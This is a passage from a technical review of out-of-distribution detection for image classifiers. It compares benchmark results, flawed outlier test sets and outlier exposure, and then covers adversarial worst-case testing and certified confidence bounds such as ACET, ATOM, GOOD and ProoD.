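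With 1,000 familiar classes in ImageNet, it is hard to judge which outliers are close to them in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet test sets into near and far outliers by how hard they were to detect. This makes near outliers harder by definition, but the size of the gap between near and far is still informative.

The table gives the AUROC of some of the roughly 40 methods tested. The methods shown all leave the trained network unchanged. ReAct clips unusually large features before computing a score, and ASH reshapes the features more drastically.

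| Score | CIFAR-10: near / far | ImageNet: near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 88.1% / 91.0% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a method's performance on small images is weak evidence of how it will perform on large ones. On ImageNet, ASH beats confidence by more than 10 points on far outliers but only about 2 on near ones.

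Outlier exposure did well on CIFAR. Its scores match those published by Wan and colleagues to the first decimal, so the two tables probably report the same runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The comparison with other methods is new. On far outliers for CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 96.7% for LogitNorm, which limits the size of the logits during training and needs no outliers. On far outliers for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure had 89.0% and ASH 93.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. They left outlier exposure out of the full ImageNet test because they had trouble finding outliers that shared no classes with the test sets.

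Fort and colleagues obtained excellent near OOD detection from transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet, which were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but showed no clear advantage in detection. A transformer's design therefore doesn't seem to be enough to improve detection without broad pre-training, although some of the scores were developed for convolutional networks and may not suit transformers well.

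Large pre-trained models gave mixed results. A classifier built on DINOv2 detected both near and far outliers better than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far outliers, but its results on near ones were inconclusive.

The benchmark also includes a version in which some familiar images are blurred, noisy or drawn in another style, and a detector should still accept them. Here the AUROC of confidence on near outliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious failure, since a person wouldn't call a blurry dog an unknown object. But the classifier's accuracy on familiar images also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%. If the classifier mislabels the blurry dog, the user needs its confidence to be low, but this test counts that low confidence as a mistake.

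### Outliers that were not outliers

The older test sets also labeled some images of known classes as outliers, which made detectors look worse than they were. *In or Out?* inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (a subset of Places365) | 59.5% |
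| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels, such as hayfield in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others come from the background. One supposed outlier shows a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, next to some oranges, which belong to one. A vision transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 misidentified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but because its confidence was low, it was scored as having detected an outlier.

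Out-of-distribution test sets that contain known objects therefore penalize better classifiers. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained a known object. Removing such images from the four test sets examined most closely lowered the miss rates, in some cases by more than half. It improved detection by Mahalanobis distance more than detection by confidence.

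The flaw persists in OpenOOD v1.5, because SSB-hard is half of its near test for ImageNet. A perfect detector would rank every true outlier correctly but treat the known objects in SSB-hard like any other familiar image. It would rank those objects correctly in only half of the comparisons, so its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or about 79%. Averaging this with 100% on a clean second test set gives a ceiling of about 90%. The best near result in OpenOOD v1.5 is 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with distorted copies of its images, which is less than 8 points below the ceiling, although it is almost 18 points below 100%.

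NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is the clean alternative. Its creators inspected every candidate image, with a classifier's top five guesses displayed to remind them what the 1,000 ImageNet classes include. They discarded any image that showed, or arguably showed, even part of an object from those classes, which left 5,879 images in 64 other classes.

The task was hard even with clean images. The best detector in their tests used the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. It still missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals can be recognized, since a transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21k labeled 92% of them as fur seals.

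Pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved detection by making classifiers more accurate, which tends to make their confidence better at detecting outliers, and by making distances between their features more informative. Other kinds of pre-training were less useful. Networks that started from CLIP were among the most accurate in the study but detected outliers poorly, and CLIP without further training did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

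The researchers also tried 17 kinds of artificial image, such as plain black, white or gray, which a camera could produce if it broke or something covered its lens. A ConvNeXt network combined with the Mahalanobis distance classified every one of these plain images as familiar, with or without pre-training. The same network's confidence flagged them all as unfamiliar, so a detector that beats confidence on photographs of animals can still fail on plain images.

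### New classes or new sources

A photograph from another collection may differ from the training images in lighting, framing or compression as well as in subject. A detector that picks up these incidental differences will score well without recognizing new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the ImageNet-OOD test set to remove this shortcut.

Yang and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those in the standard ImageNet. They removed every class that contains a known class or falls within one, such as frozen desserts, which include ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the underlying dictionary classifies them inconsistently. Some of the remaining classes were still hard to distinguish in a photograph. For example, labelers can hardly tell a viola from a violin without seeing both. Yang and colleagues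 therefore spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could distinguish, and another six hours checking images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of the table give the AUROC for detecting new classes. In the last column, the detector must separate the network's right answers from everything else, including its mistakes on familiar images.

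| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes and mistakes, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

ASH's 5.5-point gain on OpenImage-O disappears when the outliers come from the same source as the training data. None of the nine scores beat confidence by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

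ViM, one of the newer scores, can drop sharply when a photograph is zoomed in, even when the network's confidence barely changes. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had classified with almost 100% confidence. The network was still right and 98% confident, which placed the zoomed photograph above 95% of the outliers. By ViM score, the original ranked above 99% of the outliers, but the zoomed version ranked above only 62%.

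They also applied the scores to networks with random weights. The scores rated blurry images as more out-of-distribution than ordinary ones and noisy images as less so, even though an untrained network has learned no classes and all images should therefore be equally out-of-distribution.

The last column of the table shows that the largest logit, though slightly better than confidence at detecting new classes, is worse when the score must also reject misclassified images from familiar classes. Yang and colleagues traced this to those misclassified images, which the largest logit ranked as more trustworthy than confidence did, while ranking new classes nearly the same. Ordinary OOD detection counts accepting a familiar image as a success, even if the classifier labels it wrongly.

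This seems to conflict with the results on NINCO, where several scores clearly beat confidence. One reason may be that NINCO draws its images from many sources, with more than half of its classes coming from Species. The choice of networks may also matter, since the large gains on NINCO came mostly from networks with broad pre-training, which none of Yang and colleagues' networks had. Researchers still use both sets, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes them among the tests for ImageNet classifiers.

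### Which class, or any class

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that cleaner tests and better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. A classifier's probabilities express label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known classes applies, but OOD detection needs the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

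A network trained only to tell cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that differ between the two. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the network may label it with high confidence, because training didn't require it to learn the many other ways in which airplanes differ from pets. Bitterwolf and colleagues' one-euro coin example illustrated the reverse confusion, in which an ideal network gives a familiar picture the lowest possible confidence. Li and colleagues look for both kinds of confusion in real networks.

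The effect is clearest in small networks. One network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Another learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, so the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 54%.

For large networks, Li and colleagues first looked at familiar images with high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators have marked them. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters overall, since any detector will perform worse on the familiar images it finds hardest.

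They then looked at outliers with low uncertainty. On the "striped" class of Textures, several logit-based scores did about as well as chance. This is a weak example because the class often shows zebra stripes, as *In or Out?* had already pointed out. ImageNet includes zebras, so high confidence on those pictures is correct.

Li and colleagues provide better support with a broader test, which measured miss rates at 95% acceptance for 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Confidence missed 66.5% of the outliers on average, and the largest logit, energy and entropy each missed more than 60%. The next table shows some of the results.

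| Network | ImageNet-OOD: confidence / largest logit | Textures: confidence / largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% / 84.6% | 71.0% / 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% / 80.4% | 66.2% / 54.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 74.0% / 73.3% | 58.6% / 54.4% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56.2% / 44.8% | 48.0% / 34.4% |

About a quarter of the Textures images show known classes, so those miss rates are too high. ImageNet-OOD has much less of this problem, and the errors on it are large enough to matter for anyone who wants to accept nearly all familiar inputs. They are much smaller for DINOv2 than for the ResNets. With DINOv2, the largest logit beats confidence by 11 points on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues found no such advantage for any score on networks without broad pre-training.

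The evidence from text is less convincing. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pre-trained language model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. The outliers were SNLI, sentence pairs based on image captions, and QNLI, questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia. Confidence and the other scores missed 95–96% of SNLI, no better than guessing at this threshold. The miss rate on QNLI is above 92% in the paper's main text but 83–88% in its table.

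SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART can classify its pairs correctly. These pairs are a case of covariate shift, like the IMDB reviews that earlier experiments counted as outliers. A user may want a detector to accept them. QNLI is closer to a real outlier set, though its labels record a related judgment, whether a sentence answers a question.

### What features can and cannot show

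Detectors that measure distances between features don't use the softmax, but Li and colleagues find two faults in them as well. The network may never have learned a feature that separates outliers from familiar inputs, or it may have learned one that the detector can't isolate from the hundreds of others.

They measured the first fault by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of outliers, using labeled examples of both, which ordinary detectors do not have. They treated the classifier's remaining error as error that no detector based on those features could remove. For ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% with the largest DINOv2 model, so the AUROC was below 95%.

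The 5% figure is probably not a strict limit, because a linear classifier can only divide the features with a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might separate outliers that a linear one cannot. The figure shows what a simple detector could achieve with perfect knowledge of the outliers. It is still a useful comparison, because the best real detector did much worse at every model size.

Much of that shortfall comes from the second fault. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made a vision transformer worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing directions to suit one kind of outlier can therefore make a detector worse at finding another, which limits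 how much any fixed set of auxiliary outliers can help.

Using an extra class for everything unfamiliar had the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. This was a hard test because two classes are a very narrow set of outliers. In the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, an extra class trained on varied photographs had done about as well as outlier exposure.

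Li and colleagues reject two further remedies. One is to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the network's parameters that shrinks with more training data. It would vanish with unlimited familiar data, but outliers would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, a detector based on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew, until it performed about as poorly as a single network.

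The other approach is to model the density of the training data directly. A simple example shows the flaw. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers come from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A model that knows the familiar density exactly ranks numbers by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Ranking them from lowest to highest gives 92%, the best possible. A model of the same form approaches that ranking only if its mean is far below 0, which makes it fit the familiar data extremely badly.

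An ideal detector would use the density ratio, which compares how common an input is among outliers and among familiar inputs. Li and colleagues say that outlier exposure doesn't fix the basic problem because the network still has only the familiar classes to choose from. In the ideal case, though, the network's confidence does depend on this ratio. Its confidence is then a suitable measure for detecting the auxiliary outliers used in training, but later outliers may be different.

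### Outlier exposure and altered images

Li and colleagues also tested the drawbacks of outlier exposure. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but no better at detecting MNIST images, whose handwritten digits look very different from the auxiliary outliers used in training.

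They then measured accuracy on images of the familiar classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of similar objects, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these sets, which would be a poor trade for better detection of strange objects in a car that needs to recognize trucks in fog.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that outlier exposure caused a negligible drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy, about 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the 2018 figure is for unaltered images. But Li and colleagues say that accuracy on ordinary test images also fell significantly in their experiment, which is harder to reconcile with OpenOOD v1.5. They used that benchmark's code, auxiliary outliers and standard settings, yet in its published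 results outlier exposure lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.6%.

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the cost on altered images:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 40-layer Wide Residual Network | ResNet-18 |
| Outlier exposure | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | 100 epochs from the start |
| Auxiliary outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 597 ImageNet classes, reduced in size |
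| Weight of the outlier term | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most suspicious difference is the source of the outliers. The 2018 network's outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, as did CIFAR-10, so the network could not identify outliers by their source and had to rely more on what they showed. Li and colleagues' outliers came from ImageNet, so their network could lower its loss by flattening its probabilities for anything that looked like a shrunken ImageNet picture. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet pictures, including pictures of airplanes and trucks, and a network that had learned this shortcut would treat them as outliers too.

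Flatter probabilities need not change the predicted class, but in a real network, the features that identify a truck may weaken when training constantly pushes similar-looking pictures toward equal probabilities. The shortcut also doesn't explain the losses on damaged CIFAR images, which do not come from ImageNet. For those images, the longer training may matter more, because the outlier term shapes the network's features from the beginning instead of adjusting finished ones. Training with the outlier term from the start did, however, lower the error on unaltered images in the 2018 experiments.

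Training with outliers doesn't always make a network fragile either, since OpenMix had raised accuracy on damaged images. To find the cause of the loss of accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, researchers would have to train the same network with each combination of outlier set and schedule, then test all four versions on the same altered images. It would also help to know how confident the network was in its extra mistakes. If its confidence in them was mostly low, a hospital that refers doubtful scans would have more referrals but not many more undetected errors.

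### Catching foreign inputs or catching mistakes

Li and colleagues grant that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection with all kinds of scores, and their comparison of 54 networks supports this. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, part of the gain comes from having already trained on the classes in ImageNet-OOD. They advise deciding what the system is for. If it should keep working on blurry pictures or scans from a new hospital, training it to be unsure about unfamiliar-looking inputs can be counterproductive.

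Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had gone further and questioned whether OOD detection is the right goal. They argue that a safety monitor should reject a network's wrong answers, whatever kind of input caused them. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, an ideal monitor accepts x when f(x) = Ω(x) and rejects it otherwise. The usual definition of OOD depends only on where the data came from, whereas this definition depends on the network, so a better network needs fewer rejections.

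Judging a detector by whether it catches the classifier's errors also avoids having to decide where out-of-distribution begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the images became out-of-distribution, but the labels show which answers were wrong.

Suppose half of a system's inputs are original images and half are images at the first level of brightening. A perfect OOD monitor that treats the brightened images as out-of-distribution would reject all of them, even though the network classifies 80.4% of them correctly. It would accept all the originals, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of outliers with two network designs. They concluded that good OOD detection can give a false impression of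 safety and doesn't show which monitor is best at catching errors.

Their view weakens half the case against uncertainty. A photograph of a desk and a keyboard is a familiar input, so low confidence on it is a fault in an OOD detector. But it is a reasonable warning from a monitor meant to catch mistakes, because the network may well name the wrong object. This would also explain why confidence beat the other eight scores in every test by Yang and colleagues that counted mistakes.

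Out-of-distribution detection does not help when a network confidently mistakes a dog, one of its known classes, for a truck. But any answer is wrong for an input that belongs to no known class, so a monitor has to reject that input whether its job is to catch unknown classes or errors. Some users also need to find new classes. A biologist collecting photographs of unknown species, or an engineer adding new objects to a classifier, has little use for a score that mixes new classes with ordinary mistakes.

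## Worst-case tests and certified limits on confidence

A benchmark measures confidence on a fixed set of outliers but not on nearly identical images. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) give the example of a chimpanzee photograph. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly had low confidence on the photograph, but it became overconfident when they made hardly visible changes to the pixel values, each by at most 1% of its range.

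Worst-case images may be very rare when nobody is trying to fool the classifier, so an average over ordinary outliers is then more useful than a worst-case result. But the average can be badly misleading if someone might attack the classifier.

### Searching for the most confident neighbor

The worst-case test starts from an outlier and searches nearby inputs for the one on which the classifier is most confident. "Nearby" usually means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than a radius ε. With ε = 0.01, a value of 0.50 can move anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51.

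The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the confidence, takes a step in that direction, and moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. It repeats this many times, often from several starting points because a single search can get stuck at a local maximum.

The worst-case AUROC is calculated after replacing every outlier with the nearby image on which the classifier is most confident, while leaving the familiar images unchanged. A detector that ignores the image and guesses at random still scores 50%. A score near zero means that the classifier is more confident on almost every altered outlier than on almost every familiar image.

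### Training on noise and on its worst neighbors

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become confident far from the data, also proposed two training methods to lower confidence there. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) resembles outlier exposure but uses noise images z in place of photographs, and it penalizes only the largest probability:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of log(max over k of p_k(z)).

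Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half have random pixel values. The method blurs both kinds and stretches their contrast. With λ = 1, each training batch contains as many noise images as real ones.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces each z in this loss with the most confident point that a search finds within a radius of 0.3. A mid-gray pixel can then move from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but the result still looks like noise. The search takes 40 steps in training and 200 in the test. The table gives average confidence.

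| Classifier | Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its own test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise after the search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| SVHN | Noise | 72.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | Noise after the search | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
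| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| MNIST | Noise after the search | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |

On noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA has the lowest confidence possible with ten classes and an AUROC of 100%. After the search, its AUROC drops to 3.2%. ACET largely removes this weakness without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 (its error rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training).

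Neither method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. A network can evidently have low confidence on all images near a noise image and still be confident about unfamiliar objects. Later versions of ACET therefore start the search from photographs instead of noise.

### When a search finds nothing

Such training is needed because ordinary outlier exposure can fail when a search alters the outliers to evade detection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *ATOM* that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure missed 3.7% of outliers when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, and that it missed 99.9% after such a search.

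ATOM combines worst-case training with outlier mining. In each epoch, it draws 400,000 auxiliary outliers at random and uses the current network to rank them by how familiar they look. For CIFAR-10, it skips the 50,000 most familiar and trains on the next 100,000, assigning them to an extra class. Half of each batch is left unaltered, and the worst-case search alters the other half. ATOM missed 1.7% of unaltered outliers and 20.6% of altered ones, while ACET missed 12.3% and 74.5%. Removing the search but keeping the mining raised misses on altered outliers by 79 points, so mining alone gives almost no protection against them.

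Chen and colleagues also ran a worst-case test that needs no attacker. They applied 15 kinds of damage at five strengths to each outlier and kept the version that the detector scored as most in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure then missed 56.3% of outliers and ATOM missed 25.3%. For CIFAR-100, both missed more than 93%.

These figures depend on how good the search is, since failing to find a confident neighbor doesn't prove that none exists. Networks trained to have low confidence around outliers are especially hard to test. Their output can be constant there, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

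Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, used more varied starting points and added a search method that needs no gradients. They found ACET and ATOM much less robust than Chen and colleagues had claimed. When they retrained ATOM for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.01, the search reduced its AUROC on SVHN images from 94.4% to 24.1%, and the published networks did even worse.

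### Interval bounds step by step

A certified method avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on confidence that holds everywhere in the neighborhood. The true worst-case confidence lies between the highest value the search finds and this limit.

The simplest technique is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range that each layer's output can take. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of the inputs to a layer with weights W and constants b, then

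upper end = W⁺u + W⁻l + b
lower end = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight gives its largest output at the top of the input's range, and a negative weight at the bottom.

Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, and the radius is 0.1. The ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5. A one-layer network has two classes with logits

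z_A = 3x_1 − x_2 and z_B = x_1 + x_2.

For the original image, the logits are 1.1 and 0.9, so the confidence is 55%. The upper end of z_A is 3 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.5, and the lower end of z_B is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The gap between these two values is 0.8, which would limit the confidence to 69%.

This limit is higher than necessary because it sets x_1 to 0.6 in one logit and to 0.4 in the other. Subtracting the logits first gives z_A − z_B = 2x_1 − 2x_2, which is at most 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Similarly, z_B − z_A is at most 0.2. The confidence in either class therefore cannot exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. In this example the limit is exact, because the image with pixels 0.6 and 0.3 reaches it.

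With more classes, let d_kj be the upper end of z_k − z_j. The limit on confidence is the largest value, over all classes k, of

1 / (sum over j of exp(−d_kj)), with d_kk = 0.

In a deeper network, the ReLU turns a range of −0.2 to 0.3 into 0 to 0.3, and the next layer repeats the calculation. The calculation at each layer allows every input to reach its worst value at once, even when no single image produces that combination. The limits therefore tend to get looser with depth, unless training keeps them tight.

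### A guarantee around noise

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained their guarantee without interval bounds. Their method, CCU, attaches two density models to a classifier, one for the training data and one for the auxiliary outliers. Each is a sum of bell-shaped curves. CCU uses the two densities to calculate its output, which is the weighted average that describes ideal outlier exposure. The outlier curves are wider, so they dominate far from the data, and confidence there provably falls toward 1/K.

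The same formula limits confidence in a ball around any point. Let b be the highest training density possible in the ball divided by the lowest outlier density possible in it. With equal weight on both datasets, confidence is at most

(1/K) × (1 + Kb) / (1 + b).

For ten classes, confidence stays below 11% if b is below about 0.011.

Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images and found, for each, the largest radius within which CCU guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes. They then searched the same regions for images to which other methods assign high confidence. Around every noise image on all five tasks, they found an image that raised outlier exposure's confidence above its median for familiar images. CCU had a worst-case AUROC of 100%. Its error rate was close to that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (5.8% compared with 5.6%) but higher on CIFAR-100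 (25.9% compared with 23.3%). It detected ordinary OOD images about as well as outlier exposure did.

The comparison favors CCU because its own guarantee determined which regions to search. The guarantee is useless around photographs. Within a radius of 0.01 around CIFAR-100 images, Bitterwolf and colleagues could guarantee an AUROC of only 0%, and their search lowered CCU's AUROC from 93.0% to 23.3%.

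### Guarantees around photographs

Their method, GOOD, uses interval bounds during training. For each auxiliary outlier, it calculates the largest possible gap between any two logits in the neighborhood and adds a penalty that grows with this gap. The table compares it with other methods. "Under search" is the AUROC after the attack, and "guaranteed" is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within the radius.

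| Task, outliers and radius | Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Under search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 images, 0.03 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| | GOOD | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, letters, 0.3 | Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 0% |
| | GOOD | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images, 0.01 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
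| | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| | GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| | GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The house-number result is excellent. Photographs of objects look so unlike digits that confidence can stay low well beyond each original image. The result for letters is much weaker, though GOOD did notably well on unaltered letters, with an average confidence of 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure, even though neither network had trained on letters.

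On CIFAR-10 the guarantee weakened ordinary detection. Applying the worst-case penalty to all outliers lowered the ordinary AUROC to 70.0%, far below the 84.3% of a network trained without outliers. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained images of some CIFAR-10 classes after the removal of the CIFAR images themselves. If an outlier shows a truck, the network can keep its confidence low throughout that image's neighborhood only by having low confidence on trucks. The 80% version applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch and an ordinary penalty to the rest.

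GOOD hardly changed accuracy in this comparison, but all the networks compared were fairly shallow, because interval bounds are too loose for deeper ones. An accuracy of about 90% is poor for CIFAR-10.

### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, removes this restriction by certifying a separate network, a small discriminator that estimates the probability p(in|x) that an input is familiar. An ordinary classifier of any design supplies the class probabilities. Like CCU, ProoD then takes a weighted average, with weight p(in|x) on the classifier's probabilities and the rest on a uniform distribution over the classes.

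Since no class probability exceeds 1, confidence anywhere in the neighborhood is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × highest p(in|x′) in the neighborhood.

With ten classes and a highest p(in|x′) of 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 28%, however badly the search misleads the classifier. The designers also force the discriminator's final weights to be negative, so its estimate of p(in|x) falls toward zero as the features grow in magnitude. Under a mild condition, confidence therefore tends to 1/K far from the data, where K is the number of classes.

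The discriminator trains on familiar images and worst-case outliers with equal weight, which makes p(in|x) rather low even for familiar images. To restore ordinary detection, ProoD adds a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. For CIFAR-10, Δ = 3 multiplies the estimated odds that an image is familiar by about 20. In the example above, p(in|x′) rises from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%. An 85% limit would give no protection to a hospital that accepts answers above 80%.

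The next table compares the methods with CIFAR-10 as the task, SVHN images as the outliers and a radius of 0.01. The auxiliary outliers are OpenImages photographs, so the GOOD figures differ from those in the original experiments.

| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Under search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
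| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD provides its guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance, and the guarantee is nearly exact, since the search came within a point of it. But a guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is barely better than guessing. With CIFAR-100 as the task, the guaranteed AUROC on SVHN was 19.7%, well below guessing. ProoD did better with larger photographs of nine types of animal, guaranteeing 57.5% on flowers and 67.4% on aircraft.

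### Smoothing and recent defenses

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any design. It averages the network's output over many copies of the input with random noise added, and this average can change only gradually as the input changes. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses it to obtain nonzero guarantees even for standard detectors. These guarantees apply when the total squared change over all pixels is limited, while those of GOOD and ProoD apply when the largest change to any one pixel is limited, so the two are not comparable. However, *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), which certifies detectors of manufacturing defects, warns that too much noise can hide the defect.

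Most newer defenses have no certificate. *HALO* (2025) adapts a form of worst-case training from ordinary classification and reports better results than earlier methods under several attacks. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes current detectors as still highly susceptible to attack. It introduces ROSS, a detector that needs no retraining. ROSS scores many noisy copies of an input and takes the median, then adds a bonus if the scores vary little and the median is already high enough for the input to look familiar. The paper reports gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack.

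Stoica and colleagues argue that ROSS resists attacks because computing it involves no gradients. The history of ACET and ATOM gives reason for caution, as does a test of a related score in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which measures how stable a network's decision is under small changes. The score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 80% at a radius of 4/255 when the attack did not target the score. When the attack also optimized for stability, the AUROC fell to 9% because the attacked images became more stable than the clean ones. The score still made the attacker's task harder, since this second attack changed the classifier's answer less often.

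### What a bound covers

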